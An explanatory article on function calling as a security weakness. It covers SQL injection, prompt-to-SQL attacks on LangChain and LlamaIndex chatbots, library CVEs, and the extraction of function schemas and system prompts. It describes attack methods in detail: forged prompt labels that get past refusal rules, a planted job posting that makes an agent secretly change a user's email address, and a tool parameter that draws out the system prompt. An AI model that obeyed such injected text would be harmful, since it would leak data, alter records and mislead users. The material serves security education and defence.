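# Function calling as an attack surface: leaked function schemas and injection into backend databases

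## How a language model calls a function and how SQL injection works

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so by itself it cannot look up an order, send an email or change a row in a database. Developers get around this with function calling. They describe functions, which are pieces of their own code, to the model. The model replies with the name of a function and the inputs to use, and the application runs it. Many companies now call these functions "tools".

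Many functions read or write a database, so anyone who can put text in front of the model has some influence over what the application does with its data. An attacker can try to obtain the descriptions that the developer wrote for the model, which list what the application can do and sometimes show how its database is structured. An attacker can also write text that makes the application call a function with harmful inputs or run a harmful query. Web developers have known about one source of harmful queries, SQL injection, for more than two decades. In SQL injection, a database executes a visitor's input as part of a command.

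### One function call, step by step

OpenAI introduced function calling on 13 June 2023 in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). The company had fine-tuned two of its models to detect when a request needs a function and to reply in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields, with values that fit the function's inputs. OpenAI's ChatGPT could already call outside services through plugins. The June release let developers describe their own functions to the model.

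Suppose an online shop has a support chatbot and a database with a table of customers and a table of orders. The chatbot's developer has written two functions. `lookup_order(order_id)` takes an order number and returns that order's status, total and delivery address. The developer wrote its query in advance, and only the order number changes. `run_report(sql)` takes a complete query in SQL, the language programs use to communicate with most databases, and runs whatever it receives. The developer added it for questions that nobody had foreseen, such as how many parcels went out late in May. Both functions use the same database account, which can read and change every row.

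The model learns about the two functions from their function schemas. A function schema is the name, description and parameter list of a function, written for the model to read:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "lookup_order",
  "description": "Look up one order by its number. Returns status, total and delivery address.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
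        "type": "string",
        "description": "Order number, e.g. A1042"
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "run_report",
  "description": "Run an SQL query on the shop database and return the rows. Tables: customers(customer_id, name, email), orders(order_id, customer_id, status, total, address, ordered_on).",
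  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "sql": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The SQL query to run"
      }
    },
    "required": ["sql"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

A database schema, unlike a function schema, describes the tables, columns and types of a database. The two overlap in `run_report` because the developer has copied the names of the tables and columns into the description. The model could hardly write a working query without those names. Anyone who reads this function schema therefore also learns most of the database schema.

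Both functions are realistic. OpenAI's examples at the launch included `sql_query(query: string)`, which has the same form as `run_report`. *Function calling using LLMs* (Prakash, 2025) teaches the technique by building a shopping assistant that has only narrow functions like `lookup_order`. One searches for products by keyword, one fetches a product's details by its number, and one asks the user a clarifying question.

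Now suppose that a customer types a question about where order A1042 has got to.

1. The application sends the model the customer's message together with both function schemas.
2. The model replies with a function call in place of an answer. The call names `lookup_order` and gives `A1042` as the argument, which is the term for a value that the model fills in.
3. The application reads the call and runs its own `lookup_order` code, which queries the database.
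4. The application sends the model a second request, containing everything so far plus the row that came back from the database.
5. The model writes a reply for the customer, or else another function call, in which case the application goes round again.

These are the five steps in OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's current guide for developers. The call in step 2 looks roughly like this:

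```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_7f3",
  "name": "lookup_order",
  "arguments": "{\"order_id\": \"A1042\"}"
}
```

At this point the model has only produced text that proposes a call, and no query runs unless the application acts on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives the schema that the developer wrote and, later, the result, but never the function's code, so it cannot inspect `lookup_order` to find out whether it handles odd inputs safely. Anthropic runs a few functions, such as web search, on its own servers. The developer's application ordinarily runs the function, as it does for both of the shop's functions.

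*Function Calling and Tool Schemas*, teaching material from Aalto University, calls the gap between steps 2 and 3 the "execution boundary" and treats it as one of the main safeguards in such systems. The application still has to parse the arguments, validate them and decide whether to run the call. How much protection this gives depends on the developer's checks, and sample code often has few. In the horoscope example that OpenAI uses to introduce the loop, the program takes the star sign from the model's reply and passes it straight to the function, which is harmless for a horoscope. Prakash warns against invoking functions through `eval`, a Python command that executes any expression it receives, but the first version of his own shopping assistant uses `eval` to unpack the model's arguments.

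The setting `"strict": true`, which OpenAI recommends for every function, automates part of the checking. It makes the model's call reliably fit the function schema, so the call has all the required fields and no extra ones, and each value has the right type. This ensures that `order_id` is a string, but not that the order belongs to the customer in the chat. It provides very little protection for `run_report`, because a query that deletes the orders table is also a string.

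The values come from the model, which usually takes them from the conversation but sometimes makes them up. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives an example in which a user asks about the weather without naming a place, and the model fills in New York. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model supply a value that the code already has. If the customer has picked an order from a menu, the refund function should have no `order_id` parameter, and the program should insert the number. By that standard, the design of `lookup_order` is a little careless when the customer has logged in and clicked on an order.

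OpenAI inserts the function schemas into the system message, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation. The model therefore processes the schemas and the customer's messages in one context, which is why a customer can sometimes get it to repeat the schemas.

### SQL injection in an ordinary web form

Long before it had a chatbot, the shop had a web page with a box for the order number. Suppose that its programmer built the database query by gluing pieces of text together:

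```python
query = "SELECT status, total, address FROM orders WHERE order_id = '" + order_id + "'"
```

When a visitor types `A1042`, the database receives a sensible query:

```sql
SELECT status, total, address FROM orders WHERE order_id = 'A1042'
```

In SQL, quotation marks show where a piece of text begins and ends. A visitor who types `A1042' OR '1'='1` supplies a quotation mark of his own, which closes the order number early. The rest of what he typed becomes part of the command:

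```sql
SELECT status, total, address FROM orders WHERE order_id = 'A1042' OR '1'='1'
```

One always equals one, so the condition is true for every row, and the page returns the delivery address on every order in the shop. Other inputs can change or delete data, depending on the database and the account's permissions.

This is SQL injection. In their alert *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI trace it to developers who mix database commands with user data. They issued the alert after attackers used such a flaw in a file-transfer product to reach thousands of organisations.

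The cure is a parameterised query. The programmer fixes the structure of the query first, with a placeholder where the value will go, and hands over the value separately:

```python
query = "SELECT status, total, address FROM orders WHERE order_id = ?"
cursor.execute(query, (order_id,))
```

Now the visitor's quotation mark has no special meaning. The database looks for an order whose number is exactly `A1042' OR '1'='1` and finds none. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, explains the defence with almost the same input. The shop's `lookup_order` function uses this kind of parameterised query, so an attacker who gets the model to put SQL into `order_id` cannot change the query.

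Programmers have often tried to filter dangerous characters out of the input instead. CISA and the FBI call this brittle and easy to bypass, and OWASP strongly discourages relying on escaping, a related method that marks special characters so that the database reads them as plain text. Parameterised queries have long been readily available (the MySQL database has had them since 2004), but SQL injection persists. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it second, up from third the year before. Programmers evidently do not always use a well-understood remedy, and there is little reason to expect more care from people who write functions for language models in a hurry.

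A placeholder in a parameterised query can stand for a value, but not for a table name, a column name or the sort direction. If users can choose any of these, OWASP recommends that the program check the choice against a list of permitted options and reject anything else.

Placeholders cannot protect `run_report` at all. They work when a programmer has written the query before any untrusted text arrives, but here the model writes the whole query after reading whatever the customer typed. Anyone who can steer the model can therefore choose the query, and the database cannot distinguish a query the shop would approve of from one it would not.

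### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025) defines it more broadly as any prompt that alters a model's behaviour in unintended ways, including text that no human reader would notice.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text himself. A customer might tell the shop's chatbot that he is a member of staff and needs a report on all customers. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text somewhere the model will later read it, and the user may be innocent. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications they built on GPT-4. For example, they hid instructions in web pages as text invisible to visitors, and the chat assistant in the browser's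 sidebar followed them when it read the page. Emails, imported program code and images could carry instructions too. They also showed that planted text could control whether and how a model called other services.

When OpenAI announced function calling, it mentioned a working demonstration in which data returned by a tool contained instructions for the model to take unintended actions. It advised developers to use only trusted tools and to have the user confirm any step with real consequences, such as a purchase. The shop's chatbot is exposed at step 4 of the loop, where the application gives the model whatever text the database returned.

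Prakash likens these tricks to "SQL injection, but through language". Both attacks work because input that should be treated as data acts as a command, but the comparison is less useful for finding a fix. Greshake and colleagues argued that applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions. In a parameterised query, the question mark reserves a slot whose contents can never act as a command, and a model's prompt has no equivalent.

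It is less clear how much harm prompt injection does in practice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it again ranks first in OWASP's August 2026 list of top risks for language-model applications, although relatively few recorded incidents involve it. OWASP (2026) says the new edition draws on the work of hundreds of security experts and research on thousands of real incidents. The ranking seems to reflect how bad such attacks could be more than how many have happened.

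### The confused deputy

An attacker does not always need to inject SQL. If a customer gives the chatbot somebody else's order number, the model calls `lookup_order`, the parameterised query runs as intended, and the customer sees the other person's address. OWASP notes the same weakness in ordinary web applications, where attackers can replace one valid value with another that the application is allowed to look up but they are not.

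Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has more rights than its caller, and the caller tricks it into using them on his behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the incident behind the name. A company that sold time on shared computers let customers run a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let customers name a file for debugging output. One customer entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the billing records.

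The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody gave the compiler the extra permission, so Hardy did not blame it. He thought the underlying problem was that the compiler held authority from both the customer and the company and had no way to keep the two separate. He proposed a system in which the customer passes the right to write to a file along with the reference to it, so that a file name alone grants no access.

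The shop's application is in a similar position. It acts for a customer who is allowed to see only his own orders, but it queries the database with an account that is allowed to see everyone's. The call `lookup_order("A1042")` does not record whose authority it should run under.

### Functions from outside the application

So far the shop's developer has written both functions and both schemas. Many applications now take functions from elsewhere through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to data and services. Anthropic announced the standard on 25 November 2024 in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). A program that offers functions through MCP is called an MCP server. Along with the standard, Anthropic released ready-made servers for several popular systems, including the Postgres database.

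An application that uses MCP can query a server at runtime for the available functions, and it passes their schemas to the model. Prakash notes that hardcoding three functions into his shopping assistant limits what it can do but makes it easier to secure. With MCP, the list of functions can grow without any change to the application, and strangers may have written the names, descriptions and code.

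That adds a way for things to go wrong which the shop did not have before: the function itself may be hostile. OWASP draws a similar line in its list of risks for AI agents, which, in the summary in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, has separate entries for the misuse of legitimate tools and for compromised ones. Ordinary programming errors make a further case, and a function in an attack can be in any of three conditions:

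- A misused function works as designed, but the application calls it for a purpose or a person it should not serve.
- A vulnerable function has code that mishandles some inputs, for example by pasting them into a query.
- A compromised function has code, a description or a schema that the attacker controls.

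## 2023 to 2024: applications that ran SQL written by the model

The shop's `run_report` function executes whatever query the model writes. Developers were building chatbots this way before OpenAI released function calling, many of them with LangChain, an open-source library of components for applications that use language models. One component, `SQLDatabaseChain`, used a model to turn an English question into SQL, ran the SQL, and used the model again to put the result into words. Developers needed only a few lines of code to connect it to a database and a model.

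In April 2023 a security team at the chip maker NVIDIA told LangChain's developers that users could take over the query. In the test described in NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, the team used the stock phrase about ignoring all previous instructions, and the chain ran the SQL the team wanted. Four months later the preprint *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), by Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, named this kind of attack prompt-to-SQL (P2SQL) injection. In this attack, a prompt injection makes the model write a harmful database query, which the application then runs.

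### From a question to a query

The chain calls the model twice. Simplified, its code looks like this:

```python
prompt = TEMPLATE + database_schema + "\nQuestion: " + question + "\nSQLQuery:"
sql = model(prompt, stop="\nSQLResult:")
rows = database.run(sql)
answer = model(prompt + sql + "\nSQLResult: " + str(rows) + "\nAnswer:")
```

LangChain's source code does the same with more bookkeeping. The prompt starts with `TEMPLATE`, a short set of instructions that casts the model as an expert in PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, asks for a correct query, and sets the labels for the question, query, result and answer. The instructions include advice on tidy queries, such as never selecting all the columns of a table, but no rule about what a user may see or change. LangChain then adds the database schema, which it reads from the database itself, covering every table unless the developer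 names specific ones. The question goes at the end.

Suppose a user asks the shop's chatbot how many orders came in during May. The first call to the model returns a query that counts the rows of `orders` dated in that month. The model would otherwise go on to make up a result, so LangChain stops it when it begins to write the label `SQLResult`. The chain then runs the query on the database, adds the real count to the text so far and calls the model again to write a sentence for the user.

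With function calling, the model can return the query as a named argument, so the application no longer has to extract it from running text. The database receives the same query either way. `SQLDatabaseChain` has an optional query checker, off by default, but it only sends the query back to the same model for correction. The chain then runs the corrected version without further inspection.

An attacker's text can enter the prompt through the variable `question`, which the first line of code joins to the instructions, much as the shop's old web page inserted an order number into a query. It can also enter through `rows`: if a customer once typed an instruction into the address field of an order, the fourth line passes that instruction to the model whenever a question retrieves the order. `database_schema` can contain an attacker's text too, because the method that fetches it can also return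 sample data from the tables, according to LangChain's reference pages. The injected text takes effect in the third line, which runs the model's SQL with all the rights of the database account. NVIDIA's team therefore advised developers to treat the model's output as if anyone who had put text into its prompt might control it.

LangChain also offered an SQL agent. According to LangChain's developer guide *SQL*, the main difference between an agent and a chain is that an agent can query the database in a loop, as often as it needs to answer the question. A chain runs one query per question. The model sees the returned rows only after that query has run, so an instruction hidden in them can distort the answer but cannot cause another query. Sample data included with the database schema is an exception, because the model sees it before writing the query. In an agent, the model reads the rows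 from one query before writing the next, so a hidden instruction may influence the next query.

### Seven attacks on a job site

In *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (2025), the conference version of the 2023 preprint, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues tried the attacks on a small job site they had built for the purpose. Its database had a table of users, with their email addresses and phone numbers, and a table of job postings. Visitors could post a job through a web form or ask a chatbot a question, for example about the five best-paid jobs in London. Like the shop's application, the chatbot used a database account that could read every table and run any kind of command. The team built one version with LangChain and another with LlamaIndex, the other popular library of this kind, and the attacks worked on both. Both versions used GPT-3.5 with its randomness setting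 at zero.

The team assumed that the attacker had only a web browser. He could use the chatbot and the forms, but he had not seen the source code and did not know the database schema. He therefore first asked the chatbot about the tables, columns and data types, and neither library had any measure to stop the model from answering. Once he knew the structure, he could choose a query and reword his prompt until the model produced it.

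An attacker can succeed without knowing the database schema, because LangChain has already given it to the model. In one attack, the attacker asks in plain English to change a named person's phone number, and the model finds the right table and column.

Pedro and colleagues selected seven attacks and ran each one 20 times, on both kinds of chatbot where possible:

| Attack | Rules in the prompt | Attacker's text arrives through | Success on the chain | Success on the agent |
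|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the users table | Default template only | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Change a user's record | Default template only | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Read out the users table | Default template only | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Delete the users table despite a ban on changes | Added restrictions | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's data despite a ban | Added restrictions | Chat | 100% | 100% |
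| Make the chatbot deny that there are any jobs | Added restrictions | A job posting | 100% | 60% |
| Replace a user's email address | Added restrictions | A job posting | Not possible | 100% |

The 2023 preprint, with 30 runs per attack and an older version of LangChain, gives the same percentages.

The three attacks on the default template involve hardly any trickery. For the deletion, the attacker typed the SQL command into the chat box and the chain passed it to the database. For the users table, the attacker asked for its contents, and the model wrote a query that listed the columns, including email address and phone number. Nobody had told the model that a visitor must not do these things. A model that follows instructions more faithfully would not prevent these attacks, because the harmful request is the only instruction on the subject.

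### Why written rules did not hold

The team then added rules to the template. One rule allowed only queries that read data and told the model to write REFUSE if anyone asked to change the database. It had some effect. When the attacker told the model to ignore its instructions and drop the users table, the model wrote REFUSE.

The attacker got past the rule with a longer message. It told the model to act as a database assistant with permission to delete tables. It then imitated LangChain's format, with a query that deleted the table, an empty result and a confirmation that the table was gone, each under its usual label. Finally, the attacker repeated his request word for word. The text now resembled a session in which the same request had already gone through, and the model produced the same query again, this time for a real database. Pedro and colleagues found that this worked consistently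 as long as the two copies of the request were identical.

The forged labels work like the visitor's quotation mark in the web form. LangChain uses the labels to mark where the question ends and the query begins, but they are ordinary text, so anyone who types them can end the question early.

Another rule was meant to keep users out of each other's data. The application inserted the logged-in user's ID into the prompt, and the rule instructed the model to return results only for that user. The rule also included an example of a forbidden request and said that the question must not change the user ID. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query for rows whose user ID was both 1 and 2. No such row exists, so the database returned nothing.

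The attacker then said he was user 2 and asked for his own email address. The model left out the condition that limited the query to user 1, and the attacker received user 2's address. The application had a record of who was logged in, but it relied on the model to limit queries to that user. If the application's own code had added the condition, no statement in the chat could have removed it.

Pedro and colleagues accept that a developer could write tighter rules and add worked examples, but they know of no way to write a prompt that is provably safe against every input. Their own rules were fairly simple, so the 100% attack success rates do not measure how well a carefully written prompt would do. Still, it took little effort to get past a rule that had stopped the obvious attack, and an attacker who sees a refusal can keep rewording his message for as long as the application allows.

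### A job posting that attacks other users

In the remaining two attacks, the attacker puts instructions for the chatbot in the description field of the site's job-posting form, and never talks to the chatbot himself. The site stores the instructions like any other text, and they have no effect until someone asks the chatbot a question that makes it retrieve the posting.

In the milder attack, the description began with LangChain's label for the final answer, followed by a statement that there were no job postings. When an ordinary user later asked for all the job descriptions, the model wrote a sensible query and the database returned every description, but the chatbot told the user that there were no jobs. This succeeded in only 60% of runs on the agent. In the rest, the chatbot left the planted posting out of its answer or listed it alongside the others. A filter that looks for dangerous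 queries would not catch this attack, because the SQL is harmless.

The more serious attack needs an agent, because it takes several queries. An SQL agent works through a series of labelled thoughts and actions, and the planted job description imitated this format. It was written as if the agent had already reached its final answer and then received a new question, with instructions to change a certain user's email address to the attacker's, answer the original question and not mention the instruction. In the steps printed by Pedro and colleagues, the agent looked up the tables and fetched the job descriptions, including the planted one. It then changed the email address, fetched the descriptions again and gave the user a normal-looking list of jobs.

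After the address was changed, the attacker could use the site's password recovery to take over the account. The person who asked about jobs had done and seen nothing unusual. That person didn't have to own the account, because the planted text named the target and the database account could change anyone's record. Researchers returned to planted database text in 2025, when more applications had agents.

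### Seven models

The team then repeated the attacks with other models. It tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, and four models that anyone could download: Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. It did not count attacks on the default template, which worked on every model because that template had no restrictions to bypass.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Vicuna were reliable enough to run both kinds of chatbot. On all five, Pedro and colleagues bypassed both written rules and used a planted posting to falsify an answer. They also changed the victim's email address on all five, but PaLM 2 and Llama 2 either revealed the attack in the answer or kept repeating the change without ever answering the user. The team attributed this to difficulty following complicated instructions, not to detection of the attack. Guanaco and Tulu were too unreliable to run an agent, but on the chain,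 every attack that the team could properly test succeeded against them.

GPT-4 was the hardest model to attack and needed more elaborate prompts than the others. The team could not carry out the email attack on it in the preprint, but the attack works in the conference version. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, since it may only mean that nobody has yet found the right wording.

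All seven models date from 2023, so their success rates do not show how often such attacks would work on a 2026 model. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) tested a different attack, in which the model makes the server send web requests for the attacker. They ran their own web application with seven newer language models and found that susceptibility varied substantially between them. For SQL they rely on the work of Pedro and colleagues. In their view, the weakness usually lies in a component that trusts the model's output too much, and the model carries the attacker's influence to it. If that is right, a better model makes an attack less likely to succeed but leaves the weak component in place.

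### Five open-source applications

A job site built for an experiment may be easier to attack than software that people use, so the team also looked for existing applications. On GitHub, it found 559 projects that mentioned `SQLDatabaseChain`, 454 that mentioned LangChain's SQL agent and 94 that mentioned LlamaIndex's counterpart. It picked five applications, mostly by popularity. Dataherald, the best known, used a modified LangChain agent. Two came from a collection of LangChain examples, Na2SQL used LlamaIndex, and qabot used its own code to call OpenAI's models. For ethical reasons, the team installed private copies instead of attacking the public ones.

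Two outside security analysts practised on the job site and then independently attacked the five applications, with at most three hours per application. None of the five had a prompt rule about which user could see which data, so the analysts could not test bypassing one. That left three attacks: changing data through the chat, falsifying an answer with planted text, and changing data with planted text. Most of the applications ran with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so there were 23 combinations of application, model and attack to try.

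The analysts succeeded in 22 cases. The exception was the attack that uses planted text to change data, tried on one of the LangChain examples with GPT-3.5, where the application sometimes crashed for unrelated reasons. They reported that this attack was the hardest in general, because the planted text has to pass for an instruction and overcome any rule against changing data. Some applications also cut off long query results, which left less room for the planted text.

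Pedro and colleagues also tested whether a language model could find such prompts. They collected 361 attack prompts aimed at the job site, 75 of which had worked, and used a language model to produce more by rewriting them. They then trained Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, on these prompts so that it could write new ones. It had up to 40 attempts at each of the 23 combinations and succeeded in 11. These were nine of the 11 combinations with GPT-3.5 and only two of the 12 with GPT-4. The generator was much less capable than the analysts, but it had not been trained on any prompts written for these five applications, and an attacker can run such a program against many sites at little cost.

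Two design decisions blocked attacks no matter how thoroughly the attacker had misled the model. Dataherald's code rejects any query that would change data, so neither a chat message nor planted text could make it alter a record. Na2SQL runs exactly one query per prompt, so planted text returned with the result arrives too late to trigger another.

Each safeguard covers only part of the problem. The analysts could still change data in Na2SQL through chat requests and falsify Dataherald's answers with planted text. An application that combined both safeguards would still let a user read other people's records. The team later built LangShield, a set of defences that includes checking and rewriting queries.

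### What the libraries' maintainers changed

LangChain's SQL chain has two CVE numbers, which are identifiers for publicly known security flaws. NVD's *CVE-2023-36189* (2023), a July 2023 entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes an SQL injection flaw that lets a remote attacker obtain sensitive information. GitLab's *CVE-2023-32785* (2023), from October, attributes the problem to prompt injection, which lets an attacker run code of their choice against the database. NVIDIA uses this second number for its own finding. Both entries apply to versions before 0.0.247 and link to the same GitHub discussion and demonstration code, so they very probably describe the same flaw.

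In July 2023, LangChain mainly moved the chain out of its core library into a separate package, `langchain_experimental`. Anyone who still wanted the chain could keep using it by changing one line of code, as LangChain's migration guide explains, but a developer who reads "before 0.0.247" will assume that later versions are safe. The guide also points to a new chain that only writes the query and leaves the developer to decide whether to run it. The experimental package's README warns that some of the code may be dangerous outside a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems.

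The old chain still runs the model's SQL without checking it. Pedro and colleagues used LangChain 0.0.189, from before the cut-off, for their preprint and 0.1.0, from after it, for the conference version. Every attack succeeded as often on 0.1.0 as on 0.0.189.

In a note on a later code change, *Add security warning to experimental `SQLDatabaseChain` class*, LangChain's maintainers explain why they did not add a filter. They argue that the most reliable way to prevent an unwanted command is to withhold the database permission for it. The database then enforces the rule, which is easier to get right than anything the library could add. The warning tells developers that the chain may attempt to delete tables or insert data if prompted to, and that its database account should have only the permissions it needs.

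Narrow permissions protect well against the deletion of tables but less well against a user who claims to be somebody else, because a chatbot that serves all users through one account needs permission to read all their records. According to the developers' guide, narrow permissions reduce the risks but don't eliminate them. The application's developer also has to set them up, and may have chosen a ready-made chain to avoid that kind of work.

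LlamaIndex got its own NVD entry, *CVE-2024-23751*, in January 2024. The entry covers five LlamaIndex components in versions up to 0.9.34 and gives the example of an attacker who deletes a school's records by asking in English to drop the Students table. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the severity as 9.8 out of 10. The open-source vulnerability database OSV lists the last code revision known to have the flaw, but no revision that fixes it. Pedro and colleagues ran their LlamaIndex attacks on version 0.9.31, one of the affected versions.

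In October 2024 the same fault appeared in a LangChain component for graph databases, which store records as a network of linked points and usually use a query language other than SQL. GitLab's *CVE-2024-8309* (2024) still calls it SQL injection through prompt injection, and lists data theft, deletion of everything in the database and access to other customers' records among the possible results. OSV's *GHSA-45pg-36p6-83v9* (2024) scores the flaw at only 4.9 on one version of the severity scale and 2.1 on a newer one. These low scores are based on an attacker with local access to the system, but anyone on the internet can reach a public chatbot. Scores for this type of flaw seem to depend heavily on how the assessor imagines the finished application, so a low score should not reassure developers much.

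In *Words Become SQL* (2026), a magazine article about their work, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues cite three CVE numbers as evidence that the problem occurs in real libraries. One of these, *CVE-2024-36189* (2024), is a misprint. It refers to a flaw in Adobe Experience Manager, a program for managing websites, that is unrelated to language models. They almost certainly meant CVE-2023-36189, the LangChain flaw. They also acknowledge that public reports of attackers destroying a company's database in this way remain rare. They suggest limited disclosure and the newness of such systems as reasons, but few such attacks may have taken place.

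Neuron, a PHP library for building agents, had a database query function that was supposed to only read data. It enforced this in code by checking the first word of the query and searching the rest for forbidden words. In MySQL, however, a query that begins with `SELECT` can also write its results to a file on the database server. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-67509* (2025), the list of forbidden words did not cover this, so an attacker who could influence the model could create files on the server if the database account had permission to write them. Version 2.8.12 fixed the flaw.

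Neuron also had a function for changing data, `MySQLWriteTool`, which ran any SQL the model supplied. NVD's *CVE-2025-67510* notes that this is consistent with the function's name, but treats it as a high risk in an agent open to prompt injection. The function worked as its developers intended, as does the shop's `run_report`.

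## 2023 to 2026: how users learn an application's function schemas

The shop's customers see only a chat box, so an attacker who wants to send `run_report` a harmful query first has to find out that the function exists. He can often learn this from the chatbot, because the model receives the function schema, including the names of the tables and columns, before every answer. Users have been getting models to repeat this kind of text since 2023.

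### How a function schema becomes text

A developer submits function schemas in a separate field of the request from the conversation. But the model reads a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, so the provider converts the schemas to text and inserts them into that sequence.

Two days after OpenAI released function calling, a developer asked on its forum how to count the tokens in a function call, in a thread titled *How to calculate the tokens when using function call*. His own count did not match OpenAI's. The thread quotes OpenAI's documentation, which says that functions are inserted into the system message in a format the model was trained on, so they take up context and are billed like any other input. Microsoft's *understanding openai functions* gives the same explanation to developers who use its Semantic Kernel toolkit.

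Another participant in the forum thread got the model to recite the definition of a weather function. The result looked like the programming language TypeScript, with a question mark after the name of the optional parameter. He did not post his method because he did not want to explain how to exploit other bots.

Hamel Husain looked at the inserted text more closely in *Function prompts* (2025). He sent an OpenAI model sets of three, four and seven function schemas and asked it to repeat everything that came before his message. Each time, the model returned definitions in the same TypeScript-like layout. The output for the two smaller sets lacked the descriptions, but the output for the set of seven included them as comments above each definition. Husain suspected that the model had left the comments out of its earlier copies, as ChatGPT sometimes did when it rewrote code for him.

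He was not sure that he had found OpenAI's real template. However, he had put a number of his own choosing at the end of each function name, and the numbers came back correctly, so the model was clearly working from his schemas. The layout also matches the one in the forum thread. In that layout, the shop's two functions would look like this:

```typescript
namespace functions {

// Look up one order by its number. Returns status, total and delivery address.
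type lookup_order = (_: {
  // Order number, e.g. A1042
  order_id: string,
}) => any;

// Run an SQL query on the shop database and return the rows.
// Tables: customers(customer_id, name, email),
// orders(order_id, customer_id, status, total, address, ordered_on).
type run_report = (_: {
  // The SQL query to run
  sql: string,
}) => any;

} // namespace functions
```

A model can copy the function schemas in its context as easily as text the user pasted in. Providers train models to refuse some requests for their instructions, and developers can add a rule against revealing them. Both measures depend on the model recognising the request, and neither removes the schemas from the context.

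The model never receives a function's code, so it cannot leak the query inside `lookup_order` or the database password.

### Asking the chatbot

The simplest way to learn an application's function schemas is to ask its chatbot. PortSwigger, which makes software for testing website security, teaches this method in *Web LLM attacks*. The tester asks the chatbot which functions it can call, then asks for details of the interesting ones. If it doesn't answer, he asks again with a misleading context, for example by claiming to be its developer. He then sends every listed function the inputs that attackers have long used against websites. If a function takes a filename, for instance, he can try a path that leads out of the intended folder.

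At the shop, a customer might learn from his first question that the chatbot can look up orders and run reports, and from his second that one function takes an order number and the other takes SQL. He tries putting a quotation mark in the order number, but this fails because `lookup_order` uses a parameterised query. Then he asks for a report that lists every customer's email address, and the database returns it. Without the schema, he could have found the same weakness by asking for one report after another until something worked, but it would have taken longer.

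In such attacks, the shop's application is again a confused deputy. PortSwigger compares them to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a web server send requests to an internal system that the attacker cannot reach directly.

*From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) describes software that turns the results of simulated attacks into alert rules for security teams. One rule searches a chatbot's replies for function names such as `execute_sql` and for field names typical of schemas. The rule includes a note that documentation chatbots will trigger it because they describe their functions on purpose. A chatbot that explained the same functions in plain English might not trigger it, although an attacker would learn almost as much.

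The model's description of its functions may also be wrong. For example, a shop's chatbot may describe a refund function it does not have, because a shop's chatbot could plausibly have one. An attacker can check by trying to use the function. Researchers who want to report a success rate need to compare the description with the real schema, which they did not have in many of their tests.

### Parameters that ask for the context

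Some models that refuse to show their instructions in the chat will write them into the arguments of a function call. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, tried this with MCP in *exploiting mcp tool parameters*. Its researchers connected Claude's desktop application to a function that adds two numbers, and gave the function an extra parameter for a list of the available tools. The model called the function with the two numbers and a list that included functions from the user's other MCP servers.

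In May 2025, the company's researchers ran a second test, this time with a made-up function. McCauley, Kan and Bonner (2025), in *Beyond MCP*, set up a chatbot for an imaginary bank with one real function, `check_balance`, which takes a user ID and a currency. They then typed the made-up function's definition into the chat and told the model to call it. The function supposedly fetched a username, but it had a parameter for the system prompt.

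GPT-4o replied with text in the form of a function call. The argument contained the bank's system prompt and the full definition of `check_balance`. The researchers' system prompt explains when to use `check_balance` but does not contain its definition. They had supplied the definition separately, so the model must have copied it from the text that OpenAI inserted.

Two of Alibaba's Qwen models also wrote out both the system prompt and the definition. DeepSeek-V3 revealed the system prompt, but McCauley and colleagues do not say whether it wrote out the definition. All three models also tried to call the made-up function. GPT-4o did not, apparently because OpenAI's servers block calls to functions that the developer has not defined.

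The researchers wrote the schema for this test themselves, so they could check the answer against it. However, they give no success rates, and a single short function is easy to copy. They also extracted what appeared to be the built-in system prompts of ChatGPT, Claude's desktop application and the code editor Cursor, but they had no originals to compare these with.

### ToolLeak and six coding agents

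In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied a similar attack, ToolLeak, on coding agents (programs that write, edit and run code for a developer). They tested it on Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae.

The attacker installs the coding agent on his own computer and connects it to an MCP server he has written. The server offers a function with a required parameter, described as the place for the system prompt. He asks the agent to use the function, and the model fills in the parameter. He can then read the argument in the agent's window or in his server's records. Every user of a given version gets the same built-in instructions and functions, so what he learns also applies to other people's copies of the agent.

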